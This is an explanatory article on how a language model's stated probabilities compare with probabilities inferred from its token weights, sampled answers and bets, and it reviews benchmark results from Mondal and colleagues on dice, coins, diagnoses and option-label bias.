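# Stated and implicit probabilities in large language models

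## What counts as a stated and as an implicit probability

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing a weight for every possible next piece. Software then picks one piece, appends it, and runs the model again. People ask chat assistants built this way, such as ChatGPT, for probabilities, for instance that a patient has a disease, and may act on the reply. Even when nobody asks for a probability, one can be inferred from the words a model favours, how often it gives each answer over many requests, and the bets it accepts. Researchers have begun to test whether these implicit probabilities agree with the ones the model states.

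A researcher can measure the chance a language model gives a fair six-sided die of showing 2 in several ways. For example, the researcher can ask the model what the chance is. They can also give it the text "The die lands on face number" and measure the probability it puts on "2" as the next word. A third way is to ask it to roll the die in 100 separate conversations and count the twos. A fourth is to offer it a bet that wins eight dollars if the die shows 2 and loses one dollar otherwise. A model that treated the die as fair in all four tests would answer "one in six", put a probability of about 0.17 on "2", produce about 17 twos, and take the bet, which gains fifty cents on average. But the way language models work does not guarantee that the four results will match.

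A stated probability, or explicit answer, is the probability a model gives when asked for it directly, either as a number or as a choice among numbers. An implicit probability is one that an observer infers from what the model does when asked for something else.

### From raw scores to words

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed list of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands long, and at each step it gives every token on the list a raw score, called a logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to any particular total. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how an operation called softmax turns them into probabilities. The program raises the number e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. This gives each token its next-token probability,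 and the software generating the text can then draw a token at random according to these probabilities.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the weights before the draw. With score $z_i$ for token $i$ and temperature $T$, the probability becomes

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Dividing the scores by $T$ is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses the latter form.

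Suppose a model has to answer "heads" or "tails" in one token and assigns 0.6 to heads and 0.4 to tails. At temperature 1, 100 separate calls give about 60 heads, though chance will often move the count by five either way. At temperature 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the weights become 0.36 and 0.16, and heads comes up in about 69 calls out of 100 (0.36/0.52). At temperature 2, it comes up in about 55. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the top-scoring token instead, which gives heads all 100 times. Hydari and Iqbal add that when two tokens tie exactly, software typically picks the one earlier on the list, so even a model with equal weights would return the same side every time.

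The raw scores are the same in all of these cases, so anyone who infers a probability from counts has to know the temperature. At temperature 0, the counts show only which side had the higher score. Truncation settings can have the same effect. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.5, this coin lands heads every time, because heads alone has a probability of 0.6.

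A model's odds also depend on its training. A base model is trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions of the same sort. Instruction tuning trains a base model further to make it an assistant that follows requests. This changes the raw scores themselves, so a base model and its tuned version can give different odds for the same coin at the same temperature.

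Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In the experiments of *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a model with reasoning off replies in a single token, while a model with reasoning on generates many tokens first. If the reasoning in the coin example ends with "so I will go with heads", the weight on "heads" at the answer itself will be close to 1, because any randomness came from the earlier tokens. That weight therefore doesn't show how often the model picks heads, but counting final answers over many calls still does.

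### Four ways to infer a probability

The most direct measure of an implicit probability is the next-token probability of an outcome. An experimenter ends the prompt just before the outcome and reads the probabilities the model assigns to the possible continuations. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues do this for dice, coins and medical diagnoses in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*. When an outcome takes several tokens, they multiply the tokens' probabilities. They also rescale the probabilities of the listed outcomes to add up to 1, which leaves out unlisted continuations, such as "five" when the list has "5".

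This measure requires access to the scores, which is becoming harder to get. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that most deployed models do not expose token-level probabilities, and Mondal and colleagues used only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings differ for newer reasoning models. According to OpenAI, users cannot set the reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol to "none". Weaker evidence comes from the user-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, where a poster quotes an error message refusing token probabilities for reasoning models, though the same poster did get some from GPT-5.1. Direct readings of the weights will therefore come mostly from open-weight and older models, and applying them to the strongest current models requires a further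 argument.

Sampled frequency is how often an outcome appears when someone makes the same request many times. Measuring it requires many calls and a known temperature, but no access to the scores. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, typically make 200 calls per condition, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points at a true frequency of 0.6. That many calls is enough for coins and dice but far too few for an event with a probability of one in a thousand. The calls also have to be separate, because if a model writes 100 rolls in one reply, each roll can depend on the earlier ones and the model can even out the counts. Jang and colleagues therefore class a list of examples in a single reply as a description of the distribution, not as sampling from it.

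A model's confidence in its own answer is a different quantity, the probability that the answer is correct. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) measures it by ending a multiple-choice prompt where the next token must be the letter of an option, then reading the weights on the letters. (The paper also uses a separate prompt that asks the model to guess its likelihood of being right, and the reply is a stated probability.) Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe a method for open-ended questions in which the model answers, a second query asks whether the answer is true, and the confidence score is the weight on "true" relative to "false". They also describe asking the same question repeatedly and using the agreement among the answers as the confidence. This last method requires many calls to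 the model but, unlike the others, doesn't require access to the weights on tokens.

A decision reveals a probability only if the observer knows what is at stake. Suppose an action gains $G$ if an event happens and loses $L$ if it does not. On average it pays when $pG > (1-p)L$, which is to say when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

The quantity on the right is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is the better choice. For the bet on the die it is 1/9, which is below 1/6. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, point out that very different instructions can share a threshold. For example, a bet at 2:1 odds has a threshold of 33%, and so does a screening rule that counts a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

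A single decision gives only a bound on the implicit probability. A model that accepts the 2:1 bet acts as if the probability were above a third, and further bets at other odds are needed to narrow the range. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that states 60% and then turns down the 2:1 bet. At 60%, a one-dollar stake would gain 80 cents on average, so if the model cared only about expected winnings, it would seem to hold a probability below a third. Or it might just dislike gambling. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds its tests around this difficulty, because a choice depends on preferences over outcomes as well as on beliefs, and nobody can simply assume what a language model prefers.

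### The die and the answer about the die

Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about one's own answer are easy to confuse, since both can be expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. In the question about the die, a model may give the event a probability of 0.17 while its confidence that "one in six" is the right answer is near 1. The two figures do not conflict, because they measure different things. The same distinction applies to repeated answers. If a model names five different cities as a country's capital over ten attempts, the variation suggests that it doesn't know the answer, but similar variation is expected when it names the results of ten die rolls, because the rolls are random.

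Authors use the word "implicit" for different things, so two results about "implicit" probabilities may have no bearing on each other. Mondal and colleagues mean the next-token weights on outcomes in the world, such as the faces of a die. Steyvers and Peters mean confidence in the model's own answer, inferred from token likelihoods. These usages conflict on multiple-choice questions. Steyvers and Peters treat the weight that a model puts on an option's letter as an implicit measure, whereas Mondal and colleagues use the weight on the correct letter to score what they call explicit reasoning, because the question itself asks about a probability. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, use "implicit threshold" for the level of confidence at which a model is as likely to decline a question as to answer it. This threshold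 is part of the model's decision rule, not a probability of any event.

### What can be right or wrong with a report

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. In Steyvers and Peters's example, a model that reports 75% confidence on many questions is well calibrated if it gets 75% of them right. For predictions about events in the world, the same test counts occurrences instead of correct answers.

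A model's report is sufficient if, once an observer knows it, the model's action provides no further information about the outcome. Yamin and colleagues write this as $a \perp \theta \mid p$, meaning that the action $a$ and the outcome $\theta$ are independent given the report $p$. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients and, in separate conversations, recommends treatment for half of them. If that half turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the recommendations contained information about the disease that the stated 30% did not.

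Influence on action is the further requirement that behaviour should change with the report. Yamin and colleagues call reports that meet it "action-guiding". If the choice is whether to treat a patient, treatment should become more common, or at least no less common, as the stated probability of disease rises. This pattern alone does not show that confidence drives the choice. Showing that requires changing the confidence and observing the effect on the choice, which Kumaran and colleagues attempt by altering a model's internal activity.

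A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. One rule is the law of total probability: $P(A) = P(B)P(A \mid B) + P(\text{not } B)P(A \mid \text{not } B)$. For the die, let $A$ be rolling a 2 and $B$ rolling an even number. The chance of a 2 is then ½ × ⅓ + ½ × 0, or 1/6. If a model gives those four probabilities but puts the chance of a 2 at 1/4, its probabilities are incoherent.

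A report can have some of these properties and lack others. A model that gives every patient the average rate of illness is perfectly calibrated, but if its treatment decisions follow the symptoms, its reports are not sufficient. A model that assigns 1/6 to each face of a loaded die is coherent, but its probabilities are wrong. Yamin and colleagues describe an agent that reports a random number and then acts at random. It passes the sufficiency test because its actions carry no information.

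### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Two measures express the gap between a stated distribution $p$ and an implicit distribution $q$ as a single number. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Chebyshev distance is the largest single difference, $\max_i |p_i - q_i|$.

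Suppose the model with the coin states 60% heads and 40% tails, but its calls at temperature 0 are 100% heads. Each outcome is off by 0.4, so the total variation distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, and the Chebyshev distance is also 0.4. The two distances are always equal when there are two outcomes, because any probability added to one is taken from the other, but they can differ when there are more. For example, a model that gives a probability of 1/3 to each of faces 1, 2 and 3 of a fair die, and 0 to the others, is off by 1/6 on every face. Its Chebyshev distance from the fair distribution is about 0.17, while its total variation distance is 0.5.

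Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, measures how poorly $q$ approximates $p$, and it is large when an outcome has a realistic chance under $p$ but almost none under $q$. It is not symmetric. It is infinite if $p$ is the stated 60/40 and $q$ is the all-heads sample, because tails has zero probability in the sample, and about 0.51 if the two are swapped. Jang and colleagues report total variation distance. Mondal and colleagues use Chebyshev distance, Kullback-Leibler divergence and Manhattan distance. Manhattan distance is the sum of absolute differences without the halving used in total variation distance, so a Manhattan distance of 0.8 corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.4.

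## Multiple-choice answers compared with next-token probabilities

The closest comparison between a stated and an implicit probability uses the same text for both. A researcher describes a scenario, such as the roll of a die, and then either asks for the odds or stops mid-sentence just before the outcome. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) built several hundred such pairs for *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*. They called the model's reply to the question its "stated answer" and its next-token probabilities where the text stops its "revealed belief". The idea extends work by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, who in 2023 compared questions with direct completion as tests of a model's knowledge of English.

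For the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Mondal and colleagues tested newer models, added medical prompts and renamed the two measures "explicit" and "implicit" probabilistic reasoning. The new names imply less, since the weight a model gives a word is not necessarily a belief. The main finding was still that models often choose the right probability from a list but then give the possible completions of the sentence weights that do not match it.

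### One scenario, two endings

In the simplest pair, both prompts describe a fair four-sided die that someone has just thrown. The completion version ends with "The die lands on face number", and the researchers read the next-token probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the multiple-choice version, the model gets the question "What is the probability that the die lands on face 1?" and five lettered options: 1/12, 1/6, 5/12, 1/4 and 1/3. It must answer with a letter in double square brackets.

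The two versions are scored differently. For the question, Mondal and colleagues record the weight on the correct letter, here D. For the completion, they measure how far the four weights are from 1/4 each, using distances such as the Chebyshev distance, which is the largest error on any one outcome. A model can score perfectly on the question and imperfectly on the completion without contradicting itself, because the options are a twelfth apart. Choosing 1/4 implies only that the probability is closer to 1/4 than to 1/6 or 1/3, so it could be anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.29. A weight of 0.28 on face 1 would therefore be slightly wrong but consistent with the model's answer, whereas a weight of 0.6 would be inconsistent with it.

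The multiple-choice items may also be easier than they look. Mondal and colleagues print one example for each type of scenario, and in the examples about dice, coins and random choices, the correct answer is always the middle value of the five options. For the die, the options from smallest to largest are 1/12, 1/6, 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12. A model that tended to choose middling values could therefore get these items right without calculating anything. Nothing indicates that any model does this, but a correct letter is weaker evidence of a correct probability than a number the model has to produce unaided.

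Another known weakness of multiple-choice tests is that models favour certain positions in the list. Mondal and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring completions, citing work by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka in which reordering the options alone changed scores by more than ten percentage points. However, a habit of picking A cannot explain the correct answers to the printed examples, because A is not the correct answer to any of them.

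### The prompts

The benchmark has five families of scenarios.

| Family | Prompts | What the model has to complete | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 939 | The face or the total shown by one to three dice | 4 to 12 faces; an earlier roll; observations about the result |
| Statistics | 200 | The condition a hospital worker is most likely to have | Rates of three conditions; size of the groups; names and wards |
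| Coins | 162 | The number of heads or tails among two to four coins | Fair coins or coins that favour one side; an earlier flip |
| Preference | 54 | A random choice between "Left" and "Right" or "Heads" and "Tails" | Labels, order and stated odds; an earlier choice |
| Choice | 15 | A random choice among lettered options | 2, 4 or 6 options; an earlier choice |

The correct distribution is uniform for a single fair die and for the lettered options, but for coins it has to be calculated. One prompt describes two coins, each five times more likely to land on heads than on tails, so each has a 5/6 chance of heads. The correct probabilities for "2", "1" and "0" heads are therefore 25/36, 10/36 and 1/36, or about 0.69, 0.28 and 0.03.

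Dice account for more than two-thirds of the 1,370 prompts, but only 15 of these describe a plain roll, one for each combination of three numbers of dice and five numbers of faces. Another 450 come from adding every possible earlier result and asking for either the new roll or the sum of both. The remaining 474 include one or two observations, for example that the result is even. A score averaged over the whole benchmark would therefore mostly reflect how models handle extra information about dice, and only slightly whether they treat an ordinary die as fair.

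### From token weights to a distribution

For an outcome that takes several tokens, Mondal and colleagues multiply the tokens' probabilities. With $c$ for the text of the prompt and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the tokens of an outcome $o$,

$$P(o \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(t_k \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

A weight of 0.20 on "1", followed by a weight of 0.40 on "2" once the "1" is in place, gives 0.08 for the outcome 12. The researchers take the weights before any temperature setting and rescale them over the valid outcomes:

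$$q(o) = \frac{P(o \mid c)}{\sum_{o'} P(o' \mid c)}.$$

The rescaling leaves the ratio between any two outcomes unchanged but hides how much weight the model put on other continuations. This discarded mass is one minus the sum in the denominator. For the dice prompts it is below 0.02, so the rescaling hardly matters there. On the diagnosis prompts, however, it averages 0.249 for Mistral-Small-24B, and on the preference prompts it reaches 0.235. When a quarter of the weight lies outside the list, a rescaled probability of 80% for one condition corresponds to an original probability of only 60%. Some of the missing quarter may belong to other names for the same condition, in which case the ratios between the rescaled figures could also be wrong.

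### A correct percentage and the wrong diagnosis

The diagnosis prompts, which make up the statistics family, most resemble questions people might ask a chat assistant. In the printed example, a study reports that 8% of healthcare workers in maternity wards have burnout, 2% have depression and 13% have anxiety. Among the hospital's other healthcare workers, the rates are 14%, 6% and 8%. Maternity wards employ 17% of the staff. Jean is a healthcare worker in a hospital, but the prompt does not give her ward.

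The law of total probability gives the answer, as an average of the two groups weighted by their size:

- burnout: 0.17 × 8% + 0.83 × 14% = 12.98%
- anxiety: 0.17 × 13% + 0.83 × 8% = 8.85%
- depression: 0.17 × 2% + 0.83 × 6% = 5.32%

Burnout is the most likely condition. In the completion version, the model's reply already begins "Based on this data, I conclude that Jean is most likely to suffer from", and the researchers read the probabilities the model assigns to the three conditions. In the multiple-choice version, the question is "what is the probability that Jean suffers from anxiety?", with the options 8%, 9%, 54%, 13% and 57%, of which 9% is correct. The options 8% and 13% are the rates in the two groups, so choosing either suggests that the model copied a number from the text without averaging.

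Mondal and colleagues discuss one such case in detail, with different rates that average 14.56% for burnout, 10.54% for anxiety and 5.36% for depression. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B put 99.96% of its probability on the right figure in the multiple-choice version. When it completed the sentence, it put 99.08% on anxiety.

That weight is wrong on any reading of the unfinished sentence. If "most likely" means the condition with the highest probability, all the weight should go to burnout. If the model should instead spread its weight in proportion to the three probabilities, burnout should get about 48%, anxiety 35% and depression 18%. A person who used the model to summarise the data would read that the worker most likely has anxiety, even though the model would have answered a multiple-choice question on the same data correctly.

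The case is less clear evidence that the model holds two conflicting probabilities for one event, because the two versions are different tasks. The multiple-choice question can be answered from the anxiety figures alone, but to complete the sentence correctly, a model has to work out three averages and compare them before it writes the next word. The multiple-choice instructions also leave room for working, since they only require that the final answer be in double brackets and that the reply use no brackets elsewhere. Llama-3.3-70B may have had the right probability for anxiety and none for burnout. A closer comparison would use a multiple-choice question about which condition is most likely, and check the chosen letter against the completion.

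One possible cause of the error is that the model relied mostly on the first list of conditions in the prompt. The researchers generated 200 prompts by drawing each rate at random between 1% and 30% and the share of the smaller group between 5% and 20%. At least 80% of the staff therefore belong to the larger group, and its most common condition is usually the right answer. In the printed example, that condition is burnout, but the prompt first describes the maternity wards, where anxiety is most common. A model that relied mostly on the first list would choose anxiety. This explanation is a guess that the weights alone cannot confirm.

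Mondal and colleagues report that this failure extends beyond the single case. A model can strongly favour a less likely outcome over a more likely one even when it answers the matching question correctly.

### An earlier roll changes the next one

The second result is that information a model should ignore can affect its probabilities. In one prompt, a fair four-sided die lands on face 1, someone throws it again, and the text breaks off before the new result. Each face should still have a probability of 1/4, but Mondal and colleagues find that the earlier result distorts the model's probabilities for the new one. The same happens with coins.

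The tables of the 2024 version cover eleven older base models. For a single die with no earlier roll, the average Chebyshev distance from the fair distribution ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. After an earlier roll, it rose in every model and ranged from 0.13 to 0.41. Depending on the model and the earlier number, probability gathered around that number or moved away from it.

In the same tables, when the prompt asked for the sum of the two rolls, which depends on the earlier result, the distances for a single die were 0.07 to 0.16, about the same as with no earlier roll. The models could therefore add a known number to an unknown one but had trouble ignoring a known number. With two or three dice, they had trouble with both tasks. The distances for the sum were 0.13 to 0.33, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for plain rolls of the same dice.

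An earlier roll also made the stated answers of some 2024 models less accurate. After a first result of 1 on a four-sided die, five of the eleven tuned models had an error probability above 0.4 when choosing the chance of a given face on the next roll, although most had made almost no errors about a single roll. For those five, both the stated answers and the completions went wrong. Mondal and colleagues connect the finding with research by Freda Shi and others in which irrelevant sentences made models fail at school mathematics problems. They suggest that it could matter wherever a prompt contains irrelevant material, such as documents a search tool retrieved by mistake.

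### Labels and order

The choice prompts include the correct distribution, so completing them requires no knowledge of dice or medicine. A typical prompt describes a person who has to choose at random among four equally likely options, A, B, C and D, and ends just before the chosen letter. All ten models in the 2026 version still favour A.

| Model | Weight on A, 2 options | 4 options | 6 options |
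|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct value* | *0.50* | *0.25* | *0.17* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
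| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The weight on A ranges from 0.72 to 0.99 with two options and from 0.24 to 0.79 with six. On average it is 1.7 times the correct value with two options and about 2.6 times with six, so the preference for A persists in the longer list. Larger models are not reliably less skewed. Qwen3-235B, the largest model in the set, is more skewed between two options than Mistral-Small-24B, which has about a tenth as many parameters. These weights are much too far from the correct values for the spacing of the multiple-choice options to explain the difference. If both figures represent the same probability, a model that answers "1/2" to the question and puts 0.99 on A in the completion is inconsistent.

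An option's name, as well as its position, can affect the chance that a fair choice falls on it in a model's completions. In the preference prompts, the options have ordinary names, and the researchers swap their order. Llama-3.3-70B slightly prefers whichever option comes first. Mistral-Small-24B strongly prefers "Left" when it comes first but does not show the same preference for "Right" when "Right" comes first, so order alone cannot explain its choice. When the options are "Heads" and "Tails", Mistral-Small-24B favours the first one.

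Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that a high temperature would flatten these distributions, but add that current models generally run at temperatures below 1. A temperature of 0.7 would raise Llama-3.3-70B's probability for A from 0.72 to 0.79. A temperature of 2 would lower it to 0.62, but Gemma-3-27B's 0.99 would fall only to 0.91, so no single temperature would correct both models. A higher temperature would also distort distributions that should be uneven. If a prompt described one option as twice as likely as the other and a model correctly gave it a probability of 0.67, a temperature of 2 would reduce that to 0.59.

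### Where the completions are sound

The models do better on plain coin flips, where the text mentions no earlier flip. They also do well when an observation leaves only one possible outcome. In one such prompt, a four-sided die lands on a number smaller than 2, and the text stops just before the number, which must be 1. With such prompts, the model has to rule out the other outcomes but doesn't have to divide probability evenly among several.

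In the 2024 version, Mondal and colleagues found that completions could be more accurate than stated answers when a prompt contained partial information. The clearest example is a four-sided die whose result is even and greater than 2, so it must be 4. Ten of the eleven tuned models had an error probability of at least 0.95 on the matching multiple-choice question, but in the completions the median model's largest error on any face was 0.10, so it put about 0.90 on face 4. Stated answers about the total of two four-sided dice were also poor, with error probabilities of 0.87 or more for eight of the eleven models.

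Neither stated nor implicit probabilities are therefore consistently more reliable in this evidence. The 2026 version describes solid performance on the questions and frequent failures in the completions, which is the pattern described in its title. The older results include cases where a model completed a sentence correctly but chose the wrong number when asked for the probability.

The 2024 version also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the base models' completions were at least as accurate. This is relevant to whether these probabilities reflect anything a tuned assistant could be said to believe.

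### What the benchmark leaves open

Mondal and colleagues name two limits of their study: the range of cases and the wording of the prompts. They designed the prompts to cover many types of distribution, but think it would help to study more cases, such as the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events over a period of time. They would also like to see prompts with several earlier results instead of one. They tried to find wording that would help the models perform as well as possible, but different wording might have produced better completions.

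They reply that if such a phrasing exists, the models' implicit reasoning is not robust, since a small change in wording should not alter the odds of a die roll. This is a fair point, because a model whose odds depend on the phrasing is unsafe to rely on when nobody has checked the phrasing in use. But a phrasing that worked would also show that the model can use the correct probabilities in its completions. The claim that models "routinely fail to integrate this knowledge" would then apply to some phrasings, not to completion in general.

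The choice of models also limits the findings. All ten are open-weight, so none is a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. The newest are the two Qwen3 models, date-stamped 2507 (July 2025). Two others, the DeepSeek distillations, were trained on the output of a model that reasons at length before answering, but the completion prompts don't let them do the same. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a current assistant would write after reasoning through the same diagnosis.

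Other researchers have found similar skews with different prompts. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested whether next-token probabilities follow numbers given in the text. In one problem, someone draws a marble without looking from a bag of 17 red and 99 blue marbles, so "red" should get a probability of 17/116, or about 0.15. They found that even the best models they tested were poorly calibrated to such numbers, and that the choice of words, their order and their frequency all affected the probabilities. These results support the finding about labels and order in particular.

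In a small test, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025, *Certain but not Probable?*) asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model to perform ten random acts, such as flipping a coin or picking a Shakespeare play, and to reply with only the result. They wrote each prompt in two versions, one plain and one with a cue such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". They ran each version five times and recorded the token probabilities from the providers. Both models always gave a valid result. When the prompt included the word "fair", GPT-4.1 assigned a probability of 0.999 to heads and 0.924 to one face of a die.

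That face was 4, whereas the models in Mondal and colleagues' 2024 study tended to favour face 1 when completing a sentence. The two studies used different models, so the wording may not have caused the difference, but language models evidently do not all favour the first face.

The fairness cue "uniformly at random" had uneven effects. It reduced the probability GPT-4.1 gave its chosen play from 0.66 to 0.20, still far above the correct value of about 0.026. With the cue, the DeepSeek model became more predictable in four of the ten scenarios, and the probability it gave its chosen playing card rose from 0.6 to 0.994. Toney-Wails and Wails describe GPT-4.1's results for a random date as close to ideal because its probability of 0.028 is within 0.03 of the correct 0.0027, but it is about ten times too high. Absolute differences make errors look small when there are many outcomes, so the Chebyshev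 distances for the larger dice should be read with the same caution.

In separate conversations, both models described the correct odds for the scenarios. Toney-Wails and Wails present these conversations as examples and did not score them. Their study is therefore evidence of a gap in GPT-4.1, but it does not measure how often the model states a correct probability and still produces a skewed completion.

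*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tests newer open models, including Qwen3.8-27B, which is more recent than any model Mondal and colleagues tested. Its prompts also end just before the next outcome of a coin toss, but the coin has an unknown probability of heads. Earlier tosses are therefore evidence about the coin's bias and should change the prediction, unlike earlier rolls of a die known to be fair. A model that always shifted its probabilities towards past results would do reasonably well on the unknown coin and badly on the fair die, so success with the coin would not show that newer models have overcome the problem with independent rolls.

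## Whether a next-token probability is a belief

Mondal and colleagues suggest that the probability a model gives an outcome could be read as its credence, a philosopher's term for how strongly someone believes something. On that reading, a model that answers "1/4" and then puts 0.6 on one face of a four-sided die holds two conflicting beliefs about it. Otherwise, it may simply be better at answering questions than at completing sentences. Their case for a real failure amounts to this argument:

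1. A model's next-token probabilities determine what it writes.
2. A model that had taken in the odds described in a text would spread its next-token probabilities to match them.
3. Models that can state the odds correctly do not spread their next-token probabilities this way.
4. When they write, these models therefore fail to use odds that they can state.

The measurements are less disputed than the rest of the argument, at least for dice, where the model assigns almost no probability to anything outside the listed outcomes. It is less clear that the probability of one token determines the model's answer, or that a well-informed model's probabilities would match the odds at all.

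The method comes from the study of grammar. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the probabilities a model gave to English words or sentences with its answers to questions such as which of two sentences was better English. The probabilities generally gave better results, and the answers agreed with them less the further the question was from next-word prediction. For instance, a model could give "the keys are on the table" a higher probability than "the keys is on the table" and still pick the second when asked which was better. They concluded that a wrong answer about grammar does not prove that a model lacks the grammar.

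Next-token probabilities test a model's grammar directly, since a model that assigns a high probability to "are" after "the keys" has learned something about English. When the subject is a die or a patient, the probabilities are about text that mentions the die or the patient, so treating them as beliefs about the die or the patient requires a further argument.

### One token and the whole answer

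Next-token probabilities, together with the temperature and other sampling settings, determine each token a model writes. Most answers take many tokens, so a word with a low probability at one position may still appear a few tokens later.

This happened in the diagnosis prompts, where Mistral-Small-24B put a quarter of its probability outside the three listed conditions. Mondal and colleagues found that the model was starting to write the condition in bold, which begins with a pair of asterisks. A researcher would have to let the model continue past the asterisks to see which condition followed.

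In *"My Answer is C"* (2024), Xinpeng Wang and colleagues gave tuned models multiple-choice questions and compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its full written answer. In the worst cases, the two disagreed more than 60% of the time. Because a model may open with "Sure" or decline to answer, the letters' first-token probabilities can be small and unrepresentative. The mismatch persisted when the prompt told the models to start with a letter, and it was largest in models heavily tuned for conversation or safety.

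Mondal and colleagues' design avoids most of this problem. Their completion prompts stop where an outcome should come next. For the questions, the researchers measure the probability of the letter inside the double brackets rather than of the token that starts the reply. Wang and colleagues' result is therefore a stronger objection to studies that use the first token of a free reply than to this one.

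*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) deals with the problem by computing the probability of each complete phrase and grouping phrases by meaning. It treats the leftover weight separately, as "unexpressed mass". It also distinguishes between the probability of a phrase, the probability the model states as a number, and the correct probability given the evidence. In these terms, a stated 1/4 and a weight of 0.6 are two measurements that disagree, and calling either one the model's belief is an extra claim.

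### Reporting an outcome and drawing a conclusion

Whether a well-informed model would spread its next-token probability over several answers depends on the sentence. Completing "The die lands on face number" means reporting an outcome, and over many such reports each face should come up equally often. But "I conclude that Jean is most likely to suffer from" calls for a conclusion, and the right word is always "burnout". A model that put all its probability on "burnout" would be correct, yet its total variation distance from the rescaled probabilities of the three conditions would be 0.52.

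On the diagnosis prompts, only the ranking can be tested. Mondal and colleagues test it by counting how often the outcome with the most weight is also the most likely one, using only prompts that have a single most likely outcome. They find that models generally answer the diagnosis questions correctly but rarely favour the most likely diagnosis in the completion. Temperature cannot explain this, because it never changes the order of the weights. The objection therefore rules out one way of scoring these prompts, but the models still usually fail when scored on ranking.

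Models also rank outcomes incorrectly when completing sentences that report a result. When two fair coins are flipped, one head is the most likely result, and most models give it the highest probability if the text describes a single set of flips. If the text also mentions an earlier set, the completions become much less accurate, although most models still answer the corresponding questions correctly.

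Even when a text reports an outcome, a model's next-token probabilities should match the odds of that outcome only under certain conditions, which *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains with a coin toss. If the text states that someone saw the toss and always reports the result faithfully, the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" in the report should equal the coin's. If the same result can be worded in several ways, such as "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads", the probabilities also reflect which wordings people prefer.

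The dice prompts leave little room for different phrasings, but they don't specify that the rolls came from a real die. Much writing about dice consists of made-up examples, and people may not make up rolls evenly. An author who needs two rolls for an exercise might avoid using the same number twice. A model that had learned this habit would assign a lower probability to the earlier number even if it correctly represented the die as fair. This conjecture would explain why some models avoid the earlier number, but not why others repeat it. A prompt that presented the rolls as a record of a physical experiment would help test it.

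The same defence is harder to believe for the lettered options. People who invent examples may well favour A, but Gemma-3-27B gives A a probability of 0.99, which would be accurate only if they chose it almost every time.

Mondal and colleagues answer that the ability to write in line with known probabilities is worth measuring for its own sake. They are right for anyone who uses a model to simulate patients, customers or dice, since skewed completions make the simulation wrong whatever causes the skew. But this doesn't show that the skew is a belief about the die.

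### The comparison hidden in the completion

The question about Jean concerns one condition, whereas the unfinished sentence requires a comparison of three.

The answer options make the question even easier. In the printed example, the overall rate of anxiety must lie between the rates in the two groups, and only the correct option, 9%, does. A model could choose the right letter by elimination, without calculating an average, but this would not establish whether anxiety was more common than burnout.

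A matched control would follow the same text about Jean with the question "Which condition is Jean most likely to have?" and list burnout, depression and anxiety as lettered options in shuffled order. Both versions would require the same comparison and allow the same three answers. If a model chose burnout from the list but wrote "anxiety" in the sentence, its stated and implicit answers would conflict. If it chose anxiety both times, its answers would agree, and it would have failed to compare the rates.

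Neither version that Mondal and colleagues describe includes this control, and neither do the related experiments on coins, dice and random choices. The diagnosis results therefore show that models often write the wrong condition, but not that they had worked out the right one. An easier check would be to ask for the probability of each condition separately and see whether burnout gets the highest of the three.

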